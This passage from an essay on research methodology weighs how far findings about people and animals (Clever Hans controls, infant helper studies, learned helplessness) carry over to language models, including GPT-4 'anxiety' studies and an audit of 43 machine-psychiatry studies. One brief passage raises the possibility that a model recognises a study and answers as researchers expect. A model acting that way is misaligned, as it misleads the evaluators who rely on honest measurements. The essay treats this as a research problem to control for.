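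They propose a different kind of test. A chimpanzee plays with two buckets and finds that she can see through one but not the other when it is over her head. Later she meets two people wearing the buckets, and can beg for food from either. She has never watched anyone behave with such a bucket on, so they reason that if she begs from the person who can see, she must be drawing on her own experience of seeing. The philosopher Kristin Andrews replies in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind* that this test is open to the same objection. The chimpanzee may only have learned that she can do things while wearing one bucket and not the other, and may expect the same of other people. The 2024 study *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* used this kind of test and got a negative result. Two decades after publishing an early book on the subject, Povinelli had become less hopeful that experiments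 could reveal higher-order thinking in animals at all.

Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, thinks the logical problem applies to every science, not just to research on mindreading. In 1958 the philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out that if a theory uses something unobservable to link two observable events, one can always delete the unobservable part and state the link directly. Scientists don't usually give up their theories because of this. Halina agrees that behaviour reading is always a possible explanation for a single experiment, but recommends comparing many experiments that have different observable cues. A rival may be unable to see food because its eyes are closed, its head is turned, or a screen is in the way. If chimpanzees treat all of these situations alike, the best explanation is that they respond to the rival's inability to see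 the food, which the situations have in common.

By this standard, the evidence changed around 2000. In the 1990s, chimpanzees mostly failed to distinguish people who could see them from people who couldn't. Later experiments, with many different cues, found that chimpanzees could tell the difference. They may have failed earlier partly because they had to choose which of two people to beg from, an unfamiliar task that took hundreds of training trials. When they faced one person at a time, they were more sensitive to whether that person could see.

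Counting intermediate steps doesn't settle whether mindreading or behaviour reading is the better hypothesis. *Snipping or Editing?*, an essay on this debate, sets out Sober's comparison, in which mindreading has one more step. But behaviour reading may need a new rule for every new experiment, and its supporters have tended to supply the rule only after seeing the result. Halina accepts that a single observable cue common to all the experiments, such as an unobstructed line from the rival's eyes to the food, would weaken the case for mindreading. Her argument refutes the claim that such experiments could never count as evidence, but whether they have ruled out every common cue depends on the experiments themselves.

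A version of the logical problem arises for language models. Any behaviour that suggests a model shares a human process could also arise because the model has learned from text how people behave when that process operates. Suppose a model makes more arithmetic mistakes when a prompt asks it to play someone who hasn't slept. A process like human tiredness could cause the mistakes, but so could extrapolation from stories about tired people, and one experiment can't tell which. Following Halina's method, researchers could test for the effect across many situations, including ones that people rarely write about. If it appears only where the training text describes it, the model more likely learned it from text.

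### When failure misleads

Researchers can also be too reluctant to credit animals with human-like abilities. De Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for rejecting such abilities in advance. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the related mistake of measuring animals against an inflated picture of people. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth notes that simple and unconscious processes drive much human behaviour too. Researchers can make the mistake Buckner describes when they interpret some tests of language models. Few people could do RULER's common-word task without taking notes, so a mediocre score on it is little evidence that a model's attention is worse than a person's.

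Researchers once underestimated dogs in this way. In one test of object permanence, the ability to keep track of hidden objects, an experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container out of sight, leaves the treat in a new place and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often fail to find the treat, and researchers at first concluded that dogs could not track hidden objects. Voudouris and colleagues explain that the container was distracting the dogs. Results from other tasks now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

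Psychologists describe such cases with a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Performance is how well someone does on a test, and competence is the underlying ability. A student might perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction without relying on a human idea of knowledge, defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of a task under ideal conditions. They argue that AI researchers readily ask whether a model's successes are misleading but seldom ask the same about its failures. They call this omission auxiliary oversight.

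Their main example comes from Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, who tested whether small language models were sensitive to grammar. In one version, the model was given "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and had to answer 1 or 2 to indicate which was better English. In the other, the researchers checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. The models often did better on the second test. Many had learned the grammar but had trouble with the extra task of answering a question about it.

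Unequal test conditions can distort a comparison between people and language models. In one comparison, people beat models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

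Models can also fail because they do too little computation before answering. One experimental model could repeat a set of internal steps before it answered. It was given a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big, and it had to fill in what was too big. After a few repetitions its top answer was "jars", which is wrong, and after more it was "glow sticks". A third cause is interference within the network. Some small networks trained on a type of arithmetic had developed a method that worked for every sum, but answers they had memorised earlier still interfered.

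Llama's drop in performance after junk training seems partly due to too little computation, since the junk-trained model often skipped its reasoning. Calling the whole drop "cognitive decline" assumes, without checking, that the model lost competence and didn't just perform worse.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, which is to deny that a model has an ability because it works differently from a person. Whether a model can add depends on how general its method is. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no person adds that way, but one that looks up memorised sums can't, because it will fail on new ones.

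This argument is persuasive about abilities, but applying a human finding to a model still requires a process shared by people and the model. A model might lose accuracy whenever irrelevant material appears, through a mechanism that no person has. It would be chauvinistic to deny that this model is distractible, but we shouldn't expect whatever makes people distractible to have the same effect on it.

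A sceptic can also keep changing the test. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro complains that critics of AI often accept a model's performance and then dismiss it as mimicry, without saying what evidence would change their minds. He asks them to specify in advance a test that someone could run and that would also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. People who claim that a model has a human-like defect should meet the same requirements.

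### Correct answers and unintended rules

Mitchell proposes six principles for testing models, based on research with animals and infants. Researchers should watch for their own anthropomorphic bias, use controls to test rival explanations, vary the test items, examine how the system reaches its answers, separate performance from competence, and study failures, including their own null results. She also cites work by Rane and colleagues that applies the principles of animal cognition to language models, using transitive inference as a case study. An example of transitive inference is concluding that Ann is taller than Cal because Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cal. Animal researchers have long debated whether animals that pass such tests are reasoning or using learned associations.

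Mitchell's group gave people and three leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles from ConceptARC, a simplified version of the visual puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply that rule to a new grid, and the group also asked for the rule to be stated. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. For the models' other correct grids, the stated rule either did not fit the examples or fitted them without using the concept that the puzzle was meant to test.

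The models stated unintended rules three times as often as people did, which is a good reason not to rely on accuracy alone. But the models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour, and some of their odd rules used the numbers. People saw only colours, so they could not have made that mistake. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers presented the puzzles. A stated rule also may not be the one that produced the grid. The rules nearly always matched the grids the models drew, but Mitchell treats them as only a first approximation to an explanation.

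The models did badly when given images instead of text, though they sometimes stated the right rule and then failed to apply it, for example because they misjudged the size of the grid. Accuracy can therefore overestimate a model's grasp of a concept in one format and underestimate it in another.

Even varying the test items can raise new doubts. In 2023 researchers reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at analogies such as "if abc becomes abd, what does pqrs become?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis then rearranged the alphabet and asked similar questions. People did about as well as before, but GPT models did much worse, which suggested the models lacked a general ability to make analogies. The 2023 team replied that the new questions also required the models to count positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which they did poorly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf point out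 that people also have to keep count, but can easily look back at the alphabet. One way to settle such a dispute is to test the extra demand by itself. If a model can say which letter comes next in the new alphabet but still fails the analogy, counting is a poor explanation for the failure.

### Helpers and hinderers

Infants can't explain their behaviour either, and a long dispute over how to interpret it shows how much work it takes to test a rival explanation. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants of 6 and 10 months a puppet that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper. Control experiments suggested that they weren't simply drawn to upward movement, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help others.

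In 2012 a group led by Damian Scarf noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top but not when the hinderer pushed it down. They made new versions in which the climber bounced at the top, at the bottom, or at both. Infants preferred the character paired with the bouncing, and when the climber bounced in both places, their choices split evenly. Hamlin (2015) responded in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* with experiments that set bouncing against a social cue, whether the climber looked towards its goal. She argued that infants in Scarf's study might not have been able to tell what the climber was trying to do.

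Both sides were testing explanations of a preference that other laboratories had trouble finding. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animated videos and had detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. That result is compatible with a true rate from about 32% to 68%, so it is strong evidence against a preference as large as the original one, but not against a modest one. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, had twice failed to replicate a related study in which 75% of infants had chosen the helper. However, a project page from the Pontificia Universidad Javeriana lists successful replications of the hill study by the original laboratory and at least one independent group.

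*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the hill study on a much larger scale, across 37 laboratories, and found no significant preference for the helper.

That is strong evidence against the original result, but it hasn't ended the wider debate. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, report that 11-month-olds who watched puppets online looked more at one that returned a dropped ball than at one that took it away. The preference was no longer reliable if a puppet behaved inconsistently even once. They also cite meta-analyses that include the failed replications and still find an overall preference for helpers. But looking is a different measure from reaching, and averaging many small studies may overestimate the effect, for the same reasons as in the media-multitasking literature.

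Researchers spent years arguing about whether helping or bouncing explained the infants' choices, although a control can help explain an effect only if the effect exists. No large study tested whether infants reliably made those choices until 17 years after the first report.

Comparative psychology has had trouble with replication too. Many of its studies use very few animals, since laboratories rarely have dozens of chimpanzees. In a 2021 survey by Benjamin Farrar, Ljerka Ostojić and Nicola Clayton, about 90% of 210 researchers agreed that replication is important in their field, and 79% disagreed that enough of it was done. The median respondent expected to publish 80% of their studies. Suppose that 50 out of 100 studies find an effect, and 20 of the studies that find nothing go unpublished. Readers would see an effect in 50 out of 80 studies, or about 63%, instead of 50%.

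Some researchers are more positive about the field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that new animal experiments often begin by repeating an earlier one, and the psychologist Michael Beran has called the field a "beacon" for replication. But when a replication fails, researchers can often blame differences in the animals or the set-up, so a failure may be only weak evidence against the original finding. Groups such as ManyPrimates, ManyBirds and ManyDogs now pool animals from many laboratories, much as the infant researchers did. AI researchers should therefore borrow this field's controls without assuming that its published findings are reliable.

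### Controls for a model study

In a "brain rot" experiment, Pfungst's method would mean removing whatever a rival explanation depends on. To test whether brevity explains the lower scores, researchers could require the junk-trained and control models to write the same amount of reasoning, or give both the same correct reasoning up to the last step. If the gap in scores closes, the junk-trained model had mostly lost the habit of writing out its reasoning. If a large gap remains, brevity can't be the whole explanation.

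To test distractibility, researchers could follow Halina and use distractions that have little in common except being irrelevant. They might add rival needles to a retrieval task, unrelated sentences to a science question, or a second conversation in the middle of a request. If a model fails only with rival needles, its problem is specific to them and isn't evidence of general distractibility. Each version also needs a control of equal length and difficulty without the distraction.

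Researchers should give a model a second way to show an ability before they describe a low score as a lost ability. They could compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, as Hu and Frank did, or offer a few worked examples first. When two models are compared, both should get the same help. When models are compared with people, the people should get equivalent instructions and practice, and should see the material in as similar a form as possible.

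The person or model sorting the errors should not know which answers came from the junk-trained model. Likewise, in one of the helper studies, the experimenter who offered infants the two puppets did not know which one had helped. Before seeing any results, the researchers should also write down which pattern of scores would count against distractibility as the explanation and which would count against brevity.

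Finally, researchers should treat each trained model as one subject, however many questions it answers. When Llama answers 1,172 science questions, it is like one monkey doing 1,172 trials. The answers measure that trained model quite precisely, but they don't show how much the result would change if someone retrained it with the posts in a different order, or trained another model. A study needs several separate training runs for each condition, on models from more than one developer, and ideally a second laboratory that repeats the training from scratch.

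## Showing that a process is shared: lessons from animal models

Controls like these can show that irrelevant text makes a model fail, but not that it fails for the same reason as a distracted person. Biologists face a similar problem when they use rats to learn about people, and they have argued for decades about when it is reasonable to infer from one to the other.

### Descent and convergence

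Frans de Waal argues from common descent that related species which act alike probably think alike. The philosopher Elliott Sober puts the reasoning in terms of probability. If two species inherited their traits from the same ancestor, learning that one has a mental process makes it more probable that the other has it too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ancestor had a 50% chance of having the process, and that each species has a 10% chance of having lost or gained it since. Finding the process in one species then raises the probability for the other from 50% to 82%. If each species has a 40% chance of having changed, the probability rises only to 52%. Descent therefore supports inferences from people to chimpanzees much better than from people to octopuses.

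Shared ancestry gives only a starting presumption that two species share a process, even when they are fairly close relatives. Trott points out in *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?* that the effects of a treatment in mice don't always carry over to people. Researchers have also mostly used male animals, which makes the results even harder to generalise.

Distantly related species can also become alike because they face similar problems, which biologists call convergence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of western scrub jays, which hide food and seem to remember what they hid, where and when. They don't go back for worms that have had time to rot. Cuttlefish also appear to keep track of what they ate, where and when. Both animals live with an unreliable food supply, although their ancestors split more than 550 million years ago.

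Convergence is a weaker reason to expect a shared process, because different mechanisms can solve the same problem. Birds, bats and insects all fly, but a bird's wing is a modified forelimb, a bat's is mostly long fingers and an insect's is an outgrowth of its outer skeleton. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argues that convergence is also harder to establish than descent. Researchers would need to know which problem a species' ancestors faced and what else limited the possible solutions, and they seldom know this for complex mental abilities.

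Convergence is especially poor evidence for a shared weakness. Similar demands may produce similar abilities, but how a mechanism fails depends on how it is built. Bats and flies both fly, but a broken finger can ground only a bat, because its fingers support its wings. Distractibility is a weakness, so even if people and language models were equally good at picking out relevant information, they might fail at it in different ways.

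### What could stand in for descent

A language model has no ancestors in common with people, so any reason to presume a shared process must come from elsewhere, most obviously from its training on human text. Magdalena Wekenborg, a biopsychologist in Dresden who tries to induce emotions in chatbots, told Nautilus (*Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?*, 2026) that it seemed logical that methods for making people sad or stressed might also work on the models, since they had learned from human data.

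Because language models are trained on human text, we can expect human-like answers from them wherever people have written about how they respond. But this training gives us little reason to expect a human-like process, because the text alone could explain the answers. The text also includes people's beliefs about themselves, whether or not they are true. Many articles say that multitasking ruins concentration, so a model could convincingly imitate a distracted multitasker even if multitasking had no such effect. A model's behaviour may therefore match a disputed human finding only because the finding is well known.

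Similar task demands are the closest parallel to convergence. A model predicting the next word of a novel has to track who is speaking and ignore much of the other detail, as does a person reading it. We can reasonably expect both to have some way of selecting what matters. But *The potential* (Shah, 2025) lists differences in architecture, and in the kind and amount of training data, among the obstacles to using language models as theories of human thought. These differences are also reasons to doubt that people and models select information in the same way.

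Third, some effects may occur in almost anything that learns. Perhaps any learner gets worse at what it stops practising. Someone who reads only short posts and a model that trains only on short posts might then both get worse at following long arguments. This is probably the most promising basis for a "brain rot" analogy, because it doesn't require the model to have a human-like mind, and researchers could test it on programs that aren't trained on text. But it would apply to short texts of any kind, including weather reports, so it wouldn't show that trivial or popular content is especially harmful. It also has no obvious connection to using several media at once.

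### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers often study rats because they can't run the same experiment on people. To know that a rat is a good stand-in, they need to know that the relevant process works the same way in people. But if they knew that much about people, they might not need the rat. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

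One way to justify extrapolation is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a known reason it shouldn't, which Steel calls simple induction. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when researchers know least, because they then know of few differences.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives a simple example of the circle. Suppose X causes Y in one population through an intermediate step, Z. To check that the same mechanism exists in a second population, researchers would have to find out whether X causes Z and Z causes Y there. They could then tell whether X matters for Y in the second population without using any evidence from the first.

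Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the whole chain of causes in the animal, then compare it with the human chain only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. It is especially useful to compare a late stage that every effect must pass through, because an important difference earlier in the chain should show up there.

His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. They caused cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and it wasn't clear which animal was the better guide to people. Liver cancer was more common among people exposed to aflatoxins, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which is a major cause of liver cancer. Deliberately exposing people to the poisons would have been unethical, so researchers compared how the three species process them.

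The first phase was similar in mice, rats and people. In the second phase, mice were very effective at making the poison harmless, while rats and people were not. In rats, a product of the poison attached to DNA in the liver, and the affected cells had unusually many mutations of a particular kind. The same kind of mutation appeared in human cells in the laboratory. Researchers had discovered that people resembled rats more than mice at the stages that mattered, without following the whole process in a living person.

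Some philosophers doubt that even this case escaped the circle. Khosrowi accepts it as promising but thinks the method has a narrower use than it might seem. People had already been exposed to aflatoxin and some already had cancer, so the task was to work out whether the exposure had caused the cancer. Predicting the effect of something that hasn't happened yet is harder. If nobody in a region has ever received a free mosquito net, researchers can't tell from the region's statistics whether people will sleep under the nets or fish with them. Khosrowi suggests gathering other evidence, for example by asking people what they would do.

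This distinction closely matches the one between interpreting a language model's behaviour and predicting it. But the circle is much less of an obstacle when the target is a language model, because researchers can usually run the experiment on the target itself. Xing and colleagues didn't need a human finding to learn that junk posts lower a model's scores. A human finding might help explain the drop, but under Steel's method researchers would have to know the chain of causes in people before they could compare any stage of it with the model. They don't yet know whether media multitasking causes distractibility, let alone through what stages.

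### When resemblance isn't enough

In 1984 the psychologist Paul Willner set out three ways of judging an animal model of depression. Face validity is how closely the animal's behaviour resembles the human condition. Predictive validity is whether treatments that work in people also work in the animal. Construct validity, which here applies to an explanation rather than a test score, is whether the same ideas, backed by similar evidence, explain both the animal's behaviour and what happens in patients.

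Learned helplessness shows why face validity isn't enough. *When can an AI agent serve as a model of human psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) recounts its history. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier reported that dogs given shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades the accepted explanation was that the dogs had learned their actions made no difference and had stopped trying. But the passivity might instead be an animal's default response to prolonged shock, which it learns to suppress only if it has some control. Both explanations predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment.

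In 2005 a group led by José Amat found a way to distinguish between two explanations of helplessness. The researchers let rats end their shocks by turning a wheel, but silenced part of the rats' prefrontal cortex while they did so. If helplessness is learned, these rats should have been fine afterwards, because they had learned nothing harmful. If passivity is the default and control suppresses it through the silenced region, they should have become passive. A day later they were as passive as rats that had never had any control. Maier and Seligman concluded that passivity is the default. The animals had resembled depressed people even while the standard explanation of their behaviour was wrong.

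Catherine Belzung and Maël Lemoine later divided construct validity into having the right cause and having the same mechanism, and separately required an appropriate species and strain. They argued that the cause doesn't have to be physically similar, as long as it means something similar to the subject. A machine might therefore meet the requirement for cause in some cases. A computer program can't feel a shock, but it can be put in a situation where it fails whatever it does.

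### GPT-4 and the anxiety questionnaire

Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, gave GPT-4 a clinical questionnaire with 20 statements such as "I am tense". The model rated each from 1 to 4, so the total could range from 20 to 80. On the questionnaire alone it averaged 30.8, which in a person would indicate little or no anxiety. When a first-person story about a traumatic event came before each statement, the average rose to 67.8, well into the range for high anxiety. When a relaxation exercise followed the story, the average was 44.4. (The 25 individual scores that the team lists actually average 45.3, because one of the column averages is wrong.)

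Ben-Zion and colleagues sent each statement to GPT-4 as a separate request, with the story and the exercise pasted in front of it. GPT-4 therefore carried no anxiety over from one statement to the next. It processed the same story from scratch 20 times, and the effect came entirely from the text in its context. The researchers describe the term "state anxiety" as metaphorical, though they also write of "taking Chat-GPT to therapy".

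Extrapolation from training text is an obvious rival explanation, since memoirs, novels and clinical textbooks describe how people feel after an ambush or a breathing exercise. The team reworded the statements in case GPT-4 had memorised answers to the published questionnaire. This was sensible, but it doesn't rule out extrapolation, because anyone who knows how frightened people talk can answer a new question about fear as easily as an old one.

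Wekenborg and colleagues took the idea further in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. According to TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026), they used standard texts to induce seven states, including sadness, disgust and stress, in six models. The models' ratings of these states fell again after mindfulness exercises. Inducing sadness also made sentence completions more negative, as it does in people. The neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea, an outside expert in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*, notes that a neutral text lowered the ratings much less than the exercises did, but that the team measured the negative bias in only one model.

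Wekenborg defends the approach by comparing it to research on animals. Removing a gene from a mouse might produce something that looks a bit like a personality disorder. Researchers can use the mouse to study some aspects of the condition and how treatment affects them, though nobody would say the mouse has the disorder. People often ask Wekenborg whether a model might recognise the study and respond as the researchers expect. Wekenborg told Nautilus that this is possible, but that the output changes either way, and "that's the important thing".

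For some purposes that is right. If distressing messages make a hospital chatbot give worse answers, the hospital needs to know, whatever the cause. The comparison with animals is less convincing for learning how a disorder or a treatment works. A mouse that behaves like a patient can't have learned to do so from descriptions of personality disorders, so the cause may be something that it and the patient share. A chatbot could have learned the behavior from the many such descriptions in its training text. Schulz and Scheuber also point out that in the Dresden team's own data, the mindfulness text more than halved the ratings of models in which nobody had induced an emotion, so a fall in the ratings doesn't show that the text relieved anything.

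### Three criteria for a machine

Schulz and Scheuber propose three criteria for deciding whether a state in a machine is evidence about a human psychiatric process. They use "state" to mean any change in how the machine responds, whether or not it resembles a mental state.

To apply the **cause criterion**, researchers test whether the machine's history changed it. They can compare a trained model with an otherwise identical copy that didn't go through the same history, which psychiatrists can't do with a patient, running both many times because their outputs are partly random. They should also record whether the change is in an ability, in a disposition (what the model tends to do when its abilities are intact) or only in a questionnaire score, and whether it persists in a new conversation.

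Researchers meet the **alternatives criterion** when they rule out every explanation of the result that involves no human process. For a language model, the most important of these is extrapolation from training text. Others include general damage, side effects of the training procedure, habits in how the model uses an answer format, and a persona, meaning a character the model learned from text and is acting out.

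Which of these explanations are plausible depends on how the machine came to be in the state. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish three routes. In description, the input names or shows the state, as a trauma story does. In consequences, the state results from what happens when the machine acts, such as never being rewarded. In perturbation, an experimenter directly alters the machine's weights or internal activity.

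An experiment on people by Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps shows why it matters how a fear was learned. Some participants received a shock after seeing a certain face, some watched another person receive one, and some were told that the face meant a shock was coming. All three groups later showed the same fear response to the face, measured by changes in how well their skin conducted electricity. The researchers then flashed the face too briefly to be seen consciously. Those who had felt or watched a shock still responded, but those who had only been told did not. The researchers would have missed this difference if they had tested only with visible faces. A model that learns about trauma from text is in a similar position to the people who were told, so its response may match a frightened person's but have a different source.

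The **correspondence criterion** asks which human process the machine shares. Researchers have to name a theory of the human condition and its rivals, then find an intervention for which they predict different results, as Amat's group did with rats. Schulz and Scheuber work through compulsivity, in which people keep repeating an action despite its unwanted consequences. One theory is that they have weak control over their goals and keep poor track of which action brings which outcome. Another is that their habits are too strong. An experimenter could train an artificial agent to earn rewards, make the rewards worthless and see whether the agent carries on anyway. If it does, the theories predict different things about it:

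| | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent carries on | after brief or long training | only after long training |
| Knowledge of which action earns what | impaired | intact |
| Silencing the link from cue to action | doesn't help | makes the agent stop |

Nobody has run this experiment, and it would work only in an agent whose habits and goals depend on separate parts. Even a perfect match would show only that a certain kind of computation is enough to produce the pattern in that machine. Finding out whether that computation produces compulsions in patients would still require research on patients.

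### Forecasting the anxious answers

Schulz and Scheuber also devised a way to measure how predictable a result is from human writing. Before an experiment, researchers show the inducing text to at least two language models from developers other than the one that made the model under study. These models predict how a person and a language model would each score after reading the text. If they get the direction and rough size of the change right, the experiment can't distinguish a real state from a continuation of the text. If they get it wrong and the change recurs across runs, predictability from human writing doesn't fully explain the result.

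They tried this on the GPT-4 anxiety study. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each predicted what a person would score. All three correctly predicted the approximate sizes of the rise after the trauma stories and the fall after the relaxation exercises, but did not reproduce the scores for each combination of story and exercise.

The study could have been in the forecasters' training data. All of them answered that they didn't know it, which makes recall less likely but doesn't rule out subtler influence. A correct forecast shows that the published scores are no reason to believe GPT-4 had an anxiety-like state. It doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked one, since a model with such a state would give the same answers.

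Two results did not fit the forecasts. In the original study, GPT-4's score also fell after a vacuum-cleaner manual, used as a neutral text, but Schulz and Scheuber did not find this fall when they ran the experiment on newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score repeatedly dropped more after the relaxation exercises than any forecaster had expected. Schulz and Scheuber treat this drop as a starting point for studying the model's internals, not as evidence that Claude had been anxious.

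A forecast has to be made from a text, so it won't work for a state that training has put into the weights. For that case, Schulz and Scheuber suggest a "told copy", which is the model as it was before the training, with the training examples or a description of them in its context. If the told copy changes in the same way as the trained model, the result doesn't show that training did anything a description couldn't. If it doesn't change, training probably did something more, but this is weaker evidence than a failed forecast, because the same text can have very different effects in context and in training, as the experiment with invented celebrities showed.

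### What the audit found

Schulz and Scheuber applied their criteria to 43 studies that describe a machine in psychiatric terms or induce a comparable state in one.

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 11 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Alternatives | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Correspondence | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 |

(One study had no alternatives to exclude, so that row adds up to 42.)

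None of the 43 studies used a test to exclude extrapolation from training text. Sixteen did not need such a test. Seven of these induced no state, and in the other nine there was nothing for extrapolation to explain, because either the machine had never trained on text or every condition used the same input. Extrapolation was possible in the remaining 27, but none of them included a forecast or a told copy.

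In 13 studies, the data supported an alternative explanation. In 12 of these, a description, an instruction or a change in the content of the input was enough to produce at least part of the effect. One study in the audit tested whether chatbots could become addicted to gambling by letting them choose their own bets on a losing slot machine. Half of the prompts included a statement that the machine might have hidden patterns, and the chatbots' reasoning looked most like a gambler's illusion of control with these prompts.

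Only three studies tested a theory of a human condition against rival theories, and none gave a clear answer. One of them, Schulz's own preprint, is also one of the few studies to induce a state in a language model through consequences alone. It used 16 pairs of identical small models. Both models in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on what it did. That model later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. If control made no difference, this would happen about once in 65,000 attempts. The experiment is much closer to the rat studies than giving a model a questionnaire after a sad story, although it too lacks a comparison with a copy that is only told what happened.

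No human has checked the audit's ratings. Claude Opus 5.5 rated the 43 studies, and GPT-6 Astra independently rated them again. The two agreed on how to classify 41 of them, but agreed less well on the alternatives criterion. Schulz and Scheuber searched thoroughly for studies that use psychiatric terms, but their coverage of AI safety and of agents that learn by trial and error is incomplete. These limitations matter little for the main finding, because it is easy to see whether a study ran a forecast or a told copy.

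### From people to models

Schulz and Scheuber ask when a machine is evidence about people. Citing research on human media multitasking to explain a model's falling scores uses people as evidence about a machine, which changes what each criterion requires.

The cause criterion still applies, but it must now be met for both people and the model. Xing and colleagues largely satisfy it for the model, because they compared copies of Llama trained on different posts. In people, the closest equivalent to using identical copies is random assignment. The multitasking research mostly lacks it, so there is no clear causal link in people to carry over to the model.

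The alternatives criterion applies in full to anyone who interprets a model's behaviour as human-like. "Brain rot" still has several other possible explanations. Training on junk might have given Llama the persona of a careless Twitter user, which would fit both its short answers and its odd personality scores. To test this, researchers could ask a copy trained on the control posts to answer as such a user and see whether it makes the same mistakes as the junk-trained model. They could also show the original Llama a sample of the junk before each question. The comparisons with web pages and random tweets already address the side effects of training.

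Extrapolation from text does not have to be ruled out when the goal is only to make a prediction. Someone who only wants to know whether GPT-4 will give gloomier ratings after a sad story can count such extrapolation as a reason to expect that it will. But the evidence for the prediction is then what people have written about sadness, and it would be just as good if psychologists had the facts wrong. Wekenborg's hope that a model might predict how a depressed person will react to a treatment is also best understood as a hope for prediction alone. Schulz and Scheuber would treat such a result as a forecast and check it against trials in patients.

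The correspondence criterion changes most. Psychologists can use a machine as evidence about people while they still disagree about the human process, because the machine is supposed to help them choose between theories. But for a human finding to be evidence about a machine, psychologists need to have settled the question already, or at least to have theories that agree about what the machine will do. For example, heavy multitaskers might have lost some ability to filter out distractions, or they might not try very hard on dull tests, as Abrahamse and colleagues suspect. Asking a model to concentrate shouldn't help much if it shared the first process, but a better prompt might restore its scores if it had some counterpart of the second. Until psychologists know which explanation is right, the human finding supports neither prediction.

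### Looking inside the model

People have written about almost every way people behave, so a forecaster will often predict a human-like result correctly, which makes the experiment uninformative. Interpretability researchers can get around this problem by examining and altering a model's internal activity. If they change something inside the model while keeping its input the same, extrapolation from that input can't explain the resulting difference. This is why silencing the link from cue to action is the most informative test in the compulsivity experiment.

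Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, argue that researchers need two things before they can say that a model carries out the computations behind a mental disorder. They need a theory of the disorder that could apply to something with no body or subjective experience, and they need to find the computations in the model's internal processing. Without the theory, they wouldn't know which internal pattern to look for.

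Wekenborg points to recent work at Anthropic in which altering the parts of a model that were active during an emotional response made the emotion disappear from the output. This is good evidence that those parts help to cause the response. But they could represent a sad character rather than a sad state of the model, much as a novelist can have a character's grief in mind without grieving. Schulz and Scheuber raise a related doubt about steering vectors, which are fixed changes that researchers add to a model's activity to shift its answers. Researchers usually calculate these vectors from texts about the state they are studying, so the content still comes from descriptions of that state, even though the input doesn't mention it. To address these doubts, researchers could find and remove the internal feature that carries the persona, then check whether the behaviour remains. They could also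 run the same experiment on a machine that was never trained on language and so has no characters to imitate.

Schulz and Scheuber also warn that many of these tests need components that researchers can tell apart, which they think current models rarely have. Retrieval tasks may be easier to test than compulsions because the distractors are at known places in the text. Researchers could measure how strongly the distractors influence the answer in the junk-trained and control versions of Llama, then block that influence. If the junk-trained model recovered most of its lost accuracy, interference from the distractors would be a cause of its errors. If it still garbled long strings, the problem would be in copying.

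Finding interference in a language model would provide half of the comparison Steel describes. The other half would be evidence that irrelevant items intrude at a similar stage in people who multitask heavily. The change-detection test measures roughly this, but in the study of 261 people, distractors did not impair performance more in those who multitasked more.

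## Testing the analogy by its predictions: cases that succeeded and failed

Researchers can rarely trace a process stage by stage in both people and a model. A quicker test is to write down what the analogy implies about the model, then run the experiment. Several teams have done something like this with human findings or theories, and some of their predictions succeeded while others failed.

### Predicting a match and finding one afterwards

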